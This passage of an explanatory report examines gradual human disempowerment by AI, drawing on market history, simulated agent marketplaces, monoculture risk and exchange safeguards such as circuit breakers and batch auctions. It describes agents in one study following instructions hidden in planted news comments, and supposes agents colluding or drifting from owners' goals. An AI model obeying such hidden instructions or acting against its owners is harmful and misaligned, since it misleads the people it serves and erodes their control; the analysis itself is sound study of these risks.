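2. People keep these systems working for them in two ways. They influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them just by being needed, because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers, and people without wages have less to spend.
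4. Some systems already reward things that harm people, such as addictive media. AI could pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit lobbying against laws that would protect them.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

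Most of the argument depends on the influence people have because they are needed. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Their nearest example is the "rentier state", a country whose government lives largely on income such as oil revenue. Such a government depends less on taxing its citizens and can more easily ignore them. Similarly, a ruler who relies on human soldiers has to worry that they may refuse an order to fire on a crowd, whereas automated forces might never refuse.

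Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get necessities. They also warn that a remedy in one system can weaken another system. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people rely for that income on a government that no longer needs them.

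Evidence from financial markets supports part of this argument. Floor traders lost much of their influence when exchanges stopped needing their labour. But exchanges still needed investors' money, and ordinary investors got narrower spreads. The wider argument therefore depends on whether people will still have something institutions need when their work is no longer valuable.

### Assets, votes and rules

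People will still have property. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people own the capital. Their AI systems could invest it for them, and governments could tax any income the AI systems earned for themselves. On this view, a few people might come to own most of the capital, but it is hard to see how the leaders of governments and AI companies would lose power too, unless their AI systems were working against them.

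*Also very rough response*, a reply from some of the paper's authors, answers that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who can still work will not starve if they lose their savings, but someone who lives entirely on savings might. People can also keep formal power after losing real influence. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has little say over them. A commenter objected that kings lost their power through wars and executions, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual decline.

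Owners can also grow richer and still lose influence. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares them to landowners in the industrial revolution, whom factory owners overtook within a few generations. Suppose existing assets grow by 5% a year, while a new kind of capital starts at 1% of all wealth and grows by 20% a year. After 40 years the existing assets are worth seven times as much but make up only 32% of the total. However, the factory owners were people, so humanity as a whole would lose influence only if AI systems owned or controlled the new capital.

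The economist Tyler Cowen made a different objection in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025). He argued that any individual is already almost powerless against a society united against them, but that societies rarely unite this way because other people don't collude. He expects AI systems to be spread among many owners and countries, and sees no reason why they would all collude against humans. This is a good reply to the claim that AI systems will collude, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require collusion. Each company could replace its own workers for its own reasons, just as firms each automated their trading without agreeing to empty the trading pits.

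People can also vote and make rules. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, argues that politics will protect people from most forms of disempowerment, since they will still elect representatives and regulate AI. Financial markets give this some support: people decided to cancel trades after the 2010 crash, and an exchange's rules keep brokers on the New York floor. But the people who are displaced often don't make the rules, as Chicago's pit traders found. Kulveit and colleagues would add that votes may count for less when a government no longer needs the voters.

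Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios of gradual decline for including only the feedback that makes things worse. People who see themselves losing influence may organise, protest or refuse to use the technology, so a slow decline could reverse or turn into open conflict. The grain traders' lawsuit was this kind of resistance and it failed, but a few hundred or a few thousand traders have much less political influence than most of a country's workers.

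*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that greater automation would permanently disempower people only if they also lost any realistic way of regaining influence. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. The New York floor could reopen after two months because the brokers, their customers and the rules that gave the brokers a role were all still there. Reopening it would be much harder after twenty years in which nobody had trained for the job. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, even before it does.

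## How far the market evidence applies to AI agents

Nearly all of the market record concerns programs that follow rules and trade financial assets. Applying it to AI agents that shop, bid for work or manage savings takes an argument by analogy:

1. Automation changed the speed of markets, their liquidity and the way participants divide the gains.
2. It did so through general features of the programs, such as faster reactions, adaptation to whoever is on the other side, and similar designs.
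3. Environments full of AI agents share those features.
4. People in those environments should therefore expect similar effects.

The evidence for this conclusion is strongest where agents act alike or the first to respond wins, and weakest on how people and agents divide the gains.

### Whether automation caused the changes

Rules and competition changed while programs were taking over trading. In 2001, US exchanges cut the smallest price step from a sixteenth of a dollar (6.25 cents) to one cent. A seller who had to ask at least $20.0625 when the best bid was $20.00 could now ask $20.01, with or without a program. In Europe, MiFID brought in new trading venues in 2007, as algorithmic trading was growing. Anyone who simply compares spreads before and after automation will therefore attribute the effects of these changes to the programs.

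A few studies avoid the problem. Hendershott and colleagues compared shares with and without automatic quotes under the same rules, and spreads still narrowed for larger companies. Aquilina and colleagues saw in the London messages that a few microseconds decided who won a race. Automation's effect on speed and on the cost of an ordinary trade is therefore well established. Its effect on what people earn is much less certain, because India's loss figures have no comparison group without algorithms and the laboratory markets that do have one were small.

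### Trades that create value

Short-term trading is close to zero-sum, so a program's profit is mostly someone else's loss. Many other exchanges create value. Suppose a woman owns a bicycle that is worth $20 to her, and a student would pay up to $80 for it. Any price in between leaves both better off, and together they gain $60. If the student's agent bargains the price down to $30, the woman is $10 better off than if she and the student had never met, but $20 worse off than if they had met without the agent and agreed on $50.

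The laboratory markets already provide some evidence for this, since the program could profit without leaving people poorer only in the market where they placed different values on the shares.

Speed helps programs win races to trade at stale prices, but in the Wuhan bargaining experiments it led them to concede too early. The harm from speed should therefore carry over to tasks that reward being first, but not to every task that a machine does quickly.

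### How language-model agents differ from trading programs

People are more likely to fall behind AI agents because they can't handle as many conversations than because they react too slowly. A language model usually takes seconds to read a message and write a reply, which is very slow by the standards of a latency race, so a person can follow the conversation and sometimes interrupt it. But one company can run thousands of these conversations at once, at any hour, which a shop owner can't do.

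These agents also learned from human writing, so they start with some information about people, even if they don't reliably behave like them. A trading order contains little more than a price and a quantity, while agents negotiate in words and can explain that a customer needs parking or wants delivery on Thursday. That can lead to better matches, but it also gives the other side a chance to mislead the agent.

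The largest difference may be who gets the profits. High-frequency firms trade their own money, while many AI agents act for a person, who keeps the gains. People's results then depend on whether they have an agent and how good it is compared with everyone else's.

### A simulated market where the first offer wins

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which language models acted for both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The researchers invented all the customers and businesses, and no people took part.

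Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's gain was

(value if the purchase met every requirement, otherwise zero) − price.

The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal cost $12 on average, its value was $24, so a customer who found everything they wanted for $11 gained $13. A customer who paid $9 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they wanted lost $9.

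When the search tool gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, but still better than a customer who didn't check the extras and picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. The agents found out about the extras by asking, which would take a person several phone calls.

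Customers gained less when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Their gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, and 44% with GPT-5 run with minimal reasoning. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they saw.

The agents also strongly favoured whichever business made an offer first. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired a contractor, accepting the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues put the typical advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold.

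For a person who sells by hand, this could be as serious as losing a latency race. Suppose a restaurant owner answers messages between serving tables. She would offer a meal for $11, but takes ten minutes to reply. A rival's agent offers the same meal for $14 within seconds, and the customer's agent accepts. The customer pays $3 more than the owner would have charged, and the owner would have lost the sale even if she had halved her price or her response time.

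In a latency race, traders hurry because the price is about to disappear. A restaurant meal costs the same ten minutes later, so speed is an advantage only because of how the customer's agent chooses.

The experiment is limited as evidence for this. The offers in the timing test may have been equally good, as in a related test of whether agents favour businesses at the top of a list, where the three businesses were identical. If so, customers lost nothing by taking the first offer, although slow sellers still lost the sale. The simulated agents also didn't learn from one purchase to the next. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more likely to wait and compare offers.

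### A simulated job market

People who sell their work may face agents as competitors. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated an online platform where language models bid for small jobs. In each round, an agent could either bid or train, and training meant giving up the chance of income. There were no human workers, and in the main experiments a formula based on each agent's skill stood in for doing the job.

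The platform ranked bids mainly by

reputation^0.6 × (client's budget ÷ price)^0.4,

with some randomness added. On a job with a $100 budget, a worker with a reputation of 0.8 who asks for $90 scores about the same as one with a reputation of 0.6 who asks for $58. A less trusted worker can therefore win by charging much less. Software has no rent to pay, so it may be able to go on doing this for longer than a person can.

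Pay fell further when agents could see the previous round's winning prices. The average winning bid was 61% of the client's budget, compared with 71% when prices stayed secret. The agents also tended to train less. They undercut each other without communicating, by responding to what had won before. But Chiu and colleagues cite evidence that open bidding also lowers pay on platforms where all the workers are human. The platform's rules may therefore explain the fall just as well as the use of AI does. Clients also gain at least part of what workers lose.

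An AI agent can also do several jobs at once, so one with a good reputation can take every job it is likely to win. In simulations using agents that acted at random, not language models, the Gini coefficient (the measure of inequality used in the Melbourne robot experiment) was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill. It was 0.24 with 64 kinds of job, because agents could build separate reputations. The reputation system and the extra capacity can therefore produce inequality without any clever strategy. When eight language models competed with two simple programs, the top two models each had about 15% of the market; an equal share would have been 10%.

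Both results suggest which way human wages and market shares would move, but neither can show by how much. Human workers might keep jobs that need trust or physical presence, or use agents to take on more work.

### When some people have better agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a field trial with real people and real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company were interviewed by its model Claude for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then had an agent with $100 to spend. The agents bargained with each other on the office messaging system for a week, without asking anyone to approve a deal.

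The company ran the market four times in parallel from the same interviews. People exchanged goods for only one run, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. The agents in that run made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service.

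In two other runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Nobody carried out the deals from these runs, but they show what a weaker agent would have cost people. People with Opus made about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, or 12% to 13% of the average price of about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

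People barely noticed the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They may have overlooked a real loss, or cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars.

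Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no reliable difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the gain came from the higher asking prices they had named in the interview. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which results still varied substantially with the person behind the agent. People can evidently still influence what their agents achieve, though perhaps more by setting goals and limits than by choosing a bargaining style.

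The participants were volunteers bargaining with colleagues in a friendly market, and the company was testing its own models. Everyone used an agent, so the trial can't show how someone without one would have done. It does suggest that the division between fast firms and slower traders could reappear between people with better and worse agents, even when everyone has one. In a market for goods like bicycles and ping-pong balls, though, the person with the weaker agent can still end up better off.

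### Why shared errors don't cancel out

Monoculture means that many agents share a model or design, so that they err and act together. If agents make independent mistakes, some buy too much while others sell too much, and the mistakes largely cancel. Suppose each of *N* agents makes errors with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of their average error is

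*σ*² × [(1 − *ρ*)/*N* + *ρ*].

Only the first term shrinks as the number of agents grows. If *ρ* is 0.5, a million agents average out their errors no better than two independent ones would.

In an illustrative model from *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a single agent needs a reserve of $2,245 against rare losses. With 256 independent agents, each needs only $153, because they are unlikely to fail together. If all 256 share a base model, each needs $782.

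Correlated trading programs have long been part of markets. *Rise of the Machines* (2014), by the economists Chaboud, Chiquoine, Hjalmarsson and Vega, used currency-trading records that identified which orders came from computers. The computers' trades appeared to be highly correlated, yet prices became more efficient, and the correlation did not seem to make the market worse on average. But a few very bad minutes may barely change an average, and two earlier episodes show how correlated selling can do harm. Before the crash of October 1987, investors had between $60 billion and $90 billion in "portfolio insurance", formulas that sold shares as prices fell. In August 2007, funds that had chosen similar shares using similar statistical methods all sold them at once.

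### Do language models make the same mistakes?

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They set aside the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, and compared the rest. On average, a large group of these models would still have about half the error variance of a single model.

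In the study, more capable models acted more alike, and having the same developer made no reliable difference. Buying agents from several companies may therefore give less variety than it seems to. However, the 21 pairs of models compared came from only seven models, so the pattern is less certain than it would be with 21 independent observations.

Acting alike was useful when the agents had good information. In a market simulated by Ross and colleagues, prices followed the share's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming the reported value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times their baseline. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured how readily the models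 follow instructions hidden in their news. The researchers included no human traders, who might have ignored the comments or believed them too.

Agents of the same kind don't always agree. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. Q-learning agents coordinated well, but withdrew too often when there was a risk of default. Language models formed different beliefs, which made the outcome harder to predict. Many identical trading agents could therefore be a danger either because they all withdraw at once or because nobody can predict whether they will.

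### Which kinds of sameness deepen a crash

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, October 2026) separates the effects of sharing a model from those of sharing rules. It simulates a market in which AI agents manage people's savings. Every day, each client's agent checks the client's risk and trades if necessary. From time to time, it also reassesses which shares to hold. The share returns come from real US companies between 1990 and 2022, but the agents are simple rules tuned to resemble language models, and no people make decisions.

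The agents' views are highly correlated. In September 2026 one company had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use, and the chance that two random users had the same provider was 0.66. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in an agent's views reflects its client's circumstances, and uses Ross and colleagues' results to set the correlation between different providers' models at 0.48. The correlation between two clients' agents is then

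0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49,

so the whole population has about as much variety as two independent investors. Even with countless equally popular providers, the figure would be only 3.5.

Agents' shared preferences between companies barely affected crashes. If every agent prefers company A to company B, they all sell B and buy A, which moves those two prices but not the market as a whole. Shared risk rules, by contrast, make agents sell shares in general. Suppose a client has $6,000 of her $10,000 in shares, and her agent tries to keep volatility below 12%. If volatility rises to 16%, the agent cuts her shares to 12/16 of their previous value by selling $1,500 worth. If millions of agents do the same on the same day, prices fall, volatility rises, and the agents sell more.

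The table shows what happened to the worst five-day market falls caused by agents when Kohli changed one thing at a time:

| Change in the simulation | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | No detectable change |
| Views fitted more closely to each client | 6% larger |
| Different risk settings for different clients | 52% smaller |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |

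The falls also grew as agents managed more of the market, from 0.6% when they held 1% of all shares to 2.2% when they held 15%. The falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those with an older kind of automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client only once a month.

Sharing a provider still mattered if the provider made a mistake. When one provider's agents became wrongly pessimistic for five days, the market fell by about 1% if the provider had 80% of clients and 0.2% if it had 10%. This limits the reassuring result in the table, because shared views are harmless to the market as a whole only while they concern which shares to hold. If the advice from a dominant model is to get out of shares, its clients sell together, as they would under a shared risk rule.

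The danger also depends on how fast the market falls. When Kohli replayed the pandemic crash of 2020 with agents managing 10% of the market, the fall was 8.6 percentage points deeper. In a replay of the slower 2008 crisis, it was 1.5 points shallower because the agents sold early and bought back before the market reached its lowest point. *Homogeneous AI Traders, Endogenous Liquidity, and Phase Reversals in Tail Risk* notes that shared limits can make traders reduce their risk together when volatility jumps, which may soften or worsen losses.

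*Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) reaches a less reassuring conclusion about shared models. In its simulated market, agents that represent the market in similar ways end up with similar positions, which makes extreme losses more likely. Borrowing may explain part of the disagreement with Kohli, whose clients never borrow. Qiu and Han's agents build up hidden debt while markets are calm and have to sell when a shock comes. A monoculture may therefore be fairly safe among savers who don't borrow, even if it would be dangerous among hedge funds. The savers would still be exposed to the hedge funds' selling, because they own shares in the same market.

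In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers". She thought the danger would be greater if the agents' goals drifted from those their owners had set. The simulations broadly support her warning about similar responses, and suggest that the triggers deserve at least as much attention as who made the model.

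### How far agents trade on their own

As of late 2026, few AI agents appear to trade with much independence at large financial firms. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents limited in the most important financial functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

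A survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October shows how much depends on the meaning of "using agents". It covers financial firms in general, not only traders:

| How firms use AI agents | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people make | 80% |
| To act within set restrictions | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

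Officials' concern about AI agents has grown faster than the agents' role in markets. Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Thirteen months later he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The two statements are compatible because the later one describes a possible future, not conditions at the time.

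The traders St. Clair interviewed thought agents that trade for themselves were a long way off. Their reasons had little to do with whether an agent could trade well, so better models alone might not change their minds.

Individuals may hand over control sooner. In a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors that Kohli cites, 62% used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to help make portfolio decisions. Most of this is presumably advice, but Robinhood's customers can already connect an agent that places trades. Business Quarter reports that some other financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. It is still unsettled who compensates a customer when an agent makes a bad trade.

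## Market rules that protect slower participants

Some safeguards, such as a trading pause, apply to programs and people alike. Nobody has to prove that they are human, and people benefit most because they are the ones who need the time.

### Pauses for the whole market

After the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987, US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers, which stop all share trading when prices fall steeply. The current rule works like this:

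1. Before the market opens, the system calculates three trigger levels: 7%, 13% and 20% below the previous day's close of the S&P 500.
2. From 9:30 a.m. it checks the index against these levels once a second.
3. If the index falls 7%, trading in all shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. The same happens at 13%. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither can start at or after 3:25 p.m.
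4. After a halt, an auction on each share's main exchange sets its reopening price.
5. If the index falls 20% at any time, trading ends for the day.

Exchanges have struggled to choose how far prices must fall before trading halts. The first halt, in October 1997, came after a fall of only 4.5%, so exchanges raised the triggers to 10%, 20% and 30%. In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% without setting off a halt, and exchanges then lowered the triggers.

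The present levels had their first real test in March 2020. The figures below come from the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges prepared with advisers from six large financial firms:

| Date in 2020 | 7% halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
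| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The group concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm, though the exchanges were judging their own rule. Every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and second-to-second price swings soon settled. But the index fell further after each of the four halts, and nobody knows how it would have moved without them.

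The system still depends partly on people. Staff at the futures exchange CME learned of each halt on a conference call and manually stopped trading about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

On 24 August 2015, the shares in the S&P 500 were at one point worth 8% less than at the previous close, but the market-wide circuit breaker did not go off. The official index fell only 5.2% because it was still using the previous Friday's closing prices for the many New York Stock Exchange shares that opened late. These figures come from an SEC research note, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces. With up-to-date prices, the whole market would probably have stopped for 15 minutes.

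### The rush before a halt

A trader who expects a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which helps cause it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose a trader must raise cash today and the market will close for the day if it falls 7%. When it is down 6%, he might prefer to wait for a better price, but he sells because he may not get another chance.

A rule for halting trading seems to have worsened selling in China in January 2016. The new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the rule's first day, and the regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) suggests that investors may have rushed to sell for fear of being locked in.

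*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the magnet effect and finds that volatility rises sharply as the market nears a halt, which makes the halt more likely. The paper's market data support the model. But the exchanges' trade association, WFE, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the US halts of March 2020. The MWCB Working Group also rejected the magnet effect, because prices settled at levels with no obvious connection to the 7% and 13% triggers.

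That argument is fairly weak, since the magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, leaving little time to observe it. The US rule may also give people less reason to rush than China's did. A 7% fall stops trading for 15 minutes, and the market closes for the day only after a 20% fall, which has not happened under the current rule.

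A halt is also less useful when bad news justifies the fall. MIT Sloan quotes Chen asking whether the market needed so many pauses during "a major fundamental shock". A pause can bring back buyers who stayed away because they didn't know what was happening, but it can't reduce the economic damage from a pandemic.

### Price bands for single shares

The S&P 500 can be calm while one share collapses. The US limit up-limit down rule, which exchanges began to apply in 2013, deals with single shares. Under the LULD Plan, a large company's share that has been trading at $40 goes through these steps:

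1. The system averages the share's prices over the past five minutes to get a reference price, here $40.
2. It sets a band of 5% on either side, from $38 to $42. Most smaller companies get 10%, and large companies' bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.
3. No exchange may fill an order outside the band.
4. If the lowest offer drops to $38, the share enters a "limit state". Buyers then have 15 seconds to take all the offers at that price, unless the sellers cancel them.
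5. If any of those offers remain, trading stops for at least five minutes and restarts with an auction.

A computer needs far less than the 15 seconds of a limit state to search for buyers, but a person already watching the share can use that time too. A person who gets a phone alert can use the five-minute pause. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, according to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). About one limit state in nine led to a pause, so most shortages of buyers or sellers ended within 15 seconds.

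The price band would have helped people whose stop-loss orders sold $40 shares for $17 in May 2010. If the price fell 5% between pauses, it would take 17 drops to go from $40 to below $17, and the pauses alone would last well over an hour. But a reopening auction can set a much lower price in one step, so the rule slows a fall without guaranteeing a minimum price.

### Do single-share pauses work?

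The rule's hardest test came on 24 August 2015, when many shares and funds hit their limits again soon after reopening. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy traced the fund pauses to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of liquidity. Funds that moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. A five-minute pause does little to help a buyer who can't value a fund because the shares it owns haven't opened yet.

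*“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), a paper by two SEC economists, found that prices tended to return to their earlier bands after a pause. This suggests that many pauses came during a brief shortage of buyers or sellers rather than after a real change in a company's value. The finding doesn't show that the pauses caused the recovery, since prices often recover from such shortages anyway.

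To measure the effect of trading pauses, Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, compared US pauses with similar price moves from before the pause rules existed. They found that traders worked out a better price during the pause, but that volatility rose and liquidity fell afterwards. However, the market may have changed in other ways between the two periods.

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, avoided this problem by using the Tokyo exchange's price limits, which are set in yen rather than percentages. Suppose all shares priced between ¥1,000 and ¥1,500 have a ¥30 limit. A 2.5% fall is ¥25 on a ¥1,000 share, which keeps trading, but ¥35 on a ¥1,400 share, which pauses. The two companies may have had equally bad news, so the difference in their later trading is good evidence of the pause's effect.

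Tokyo's trading pauses reduced volatility and narrowed spreads. During a pause, traders could see the orders building up, and some placed opposing orders that moved the price back. Most of these pauses happened at the morning opening, and half lasted three minutes or less. The benefits were smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, so people who sell in a crash may get the least help.

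Guillaumie and colleagues found that after trading pauses in Europe, volatility was lower but spreads were wider. When a share's main exchange paused trading, trading also nearly stopped on smaller exchanges that stayed open, because investors waited for the main exchange to set a price.

US exchanges planned to start trading overnight on 6 December 2026, mainly to serve overseas investors, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Price limits are much wider overnight. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), a share that closes at $40 and last trades at $38 in the early evening can trade anywhere between $30.40 and $48 from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Trading does not pause automatically when the price hits a limit, though the share's main exchange can stop trading until morning. An American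 with a standing order may therefore be asleep when the limits offer the least protection.

An online marketplace for AI agents could copy price bands for standard goods, for example by holding any sale priced more than 20% above or below the past hour's average until both agents' owners confirm it. This would not work when agents bargain over a second-hand bicycle or a one-off design job, because there is no recent price to compare with. Posts on a social network have no price, but the network could briefly stop people and agents from resharing a post that is spreading unusually fast.

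### Batch auctions

Trading pauses don't prevent latency races, because a race ends long before a price moves 5%. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that continuous trading causes these races, since an exchange that handles messages one at a time always rewards whoever is first, however small the lead.

"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" found that the typical price gap between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011. Competition had made the winning traders faster, but the profit from a typical gap hardly changed.

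One proposed remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and keeps them secret. It then finds the single price at which the amount traders want to buy matches the amount they want to sell, and executes all trades at that price. Orders that arrive in the same interval count as simultaneous.

Suppose a market maker is offering 300 shares at 100.01 when news from Chicago makes them worth 100.05. The news arrives 20 milliseconds into an interval:

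| Time in milliseconds | Event | Continuous trading | 100-millisecond batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.050 | First fast trader's order to buy arrives | Buys 300 shares at 100.01 | Waits |
| 20.055 | Second fast trader's order arrives | Fails | Waits |
| 20.060 | Market maker's cancellation arrives | Too late | Removes the offer |
| 100.000 | Interval ends | – | No stale offer is left to buy |
| | Market maker's loss | $12 | $0 |

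The first trader's 10-microsecond lead would still matter if the interval ended between that trader's order and the cancellation. If news arrives at random moments, this happens about once in 10,000 races.

Batch auctions also help people who could never cancel in time. Suppose a woman has a standing offer to sell 100 shares at $100.01 when their value rises to $100.05. In continuous trading, the first fast trader buys them at her price, and she loses $4. In a batch auction, fast traders have to compete on price. If one bids $100.05 and another bids $100.04, the auction price must be at least $100.04, so she loses no more than $1. This protection depends on at least two traders wanting her shares.

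Orders would wait 50 milliseconds on average, which no person would notice. A bigger difficulty is that if one exchange switches to auctions alone, prices on exchanges that trade continuously may move while its orders wait. Aquilina and colleagues used data from continuous trading, not from an exchange that had switched, to estimate what investors would save without races. Cboe Europe runs auctions of up to 100 milliseconds alongside its continuous market, so stale offers remain in the continuous market. In March 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading.

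The idea applies easily to shopping agents. If a customer's agent collected offers for 15 minutes before comparing them, a restaurant owner who needs ten minutes to reply could still win with a cheaper meal. Job platforms could also set a deadline for sealed bids, but that wouldn't stop an agent from bidding on 1,000 jobs while a person bids on three.

### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming messages. The best-known one belongs to the US exchange IEX, which sends messages through 38 miles of coiled fibre to delay them by 350 microseconds.

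IEX delays incoming orders but not the price data it receives from other exchanges. If it delayed both equally, the delay would not change which arrived first. Suppose a pension fund has asked IEX to keep its bid at the midpoint, which is 100.00. The midpoint elsewhere falls to 99.97, and a fast trader immediately tries to sell to the fund at 100.00. While that order is still in the fibre, IEX moves the fund's bid to 99.97, so the fund avoids overpaying without having to be any faster. An ordinary fixed-price order isn't protected this way, because its owner's cancellation has to go through the same fibre.

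Edwin Hu, an SEC economist, found in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* that spreads narrowed and prices became more efficient after IEX became an exchange in 2016. That change also required other traders to respect IEX's quotes, so IEX's access delay may not explain all of the improvement. NYSE American copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later.

Other designs delay only some traders. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began holding most orders for one to three milliseconds but exempted some traders who were posting new prices. These traders could then see a large order reach other exchanges and withdraw their offers on Alpha before the rest of it arrived. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that the delay protected the exempt traders but raised costs for other investors. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*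 (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) found no effect on trading costs across the whole Canadian market. The disagreement may matter more to a fund that needs shares from several exchanges at once than to someone buying 100 shares.

US regulators have been wary of such one-sided delays. In 2020 the SEC rejected the exchange Cboe EDGA's plan to delay only orders that take existing offers. The SEC did approve an order type at another exchange, IEX, that automatically moves to a less generous price when IEX predicts a price change, and a court upheld the approval in 2022. Anyone can use the IEX order, although professional market makers probably benefit most.

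When agents bargain in words, a delay would have to last minutes or hours to help a person, which would annoy customers who want an immediate answer. A fixed deadline for comparing offers gives slow sellers the same protection and is easier for customers to plan around. A delay may work better in online discussions, where holding every reply for ten minutes would prevent agents from filling a thread before people had read the first message.

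### Duties to keep quoting

Exchanges usually give registered market makers some privileges in return for a duty to post prices. Before 2010 a firm could meet this duty with a stub quote, such as a bid of one cent for a $40 share.

In November 2010 the SEC approved rules that banned stub quotes. For most of the day, a registered market maker's new quote for a large company must be within 8% of the best price, so when the best bid is $40, it must bid at least $36.80. For smaller companies the limit is 30%. The ban removes absurd prices with almost no downside, but it doesn't preserve much liquidity in a crash. A market maker has to bid for only 100 shares, and if the best bid falls to $30, its bid can fall to $27.60. High-frequency firms that don't register as market makers don't have to quote.

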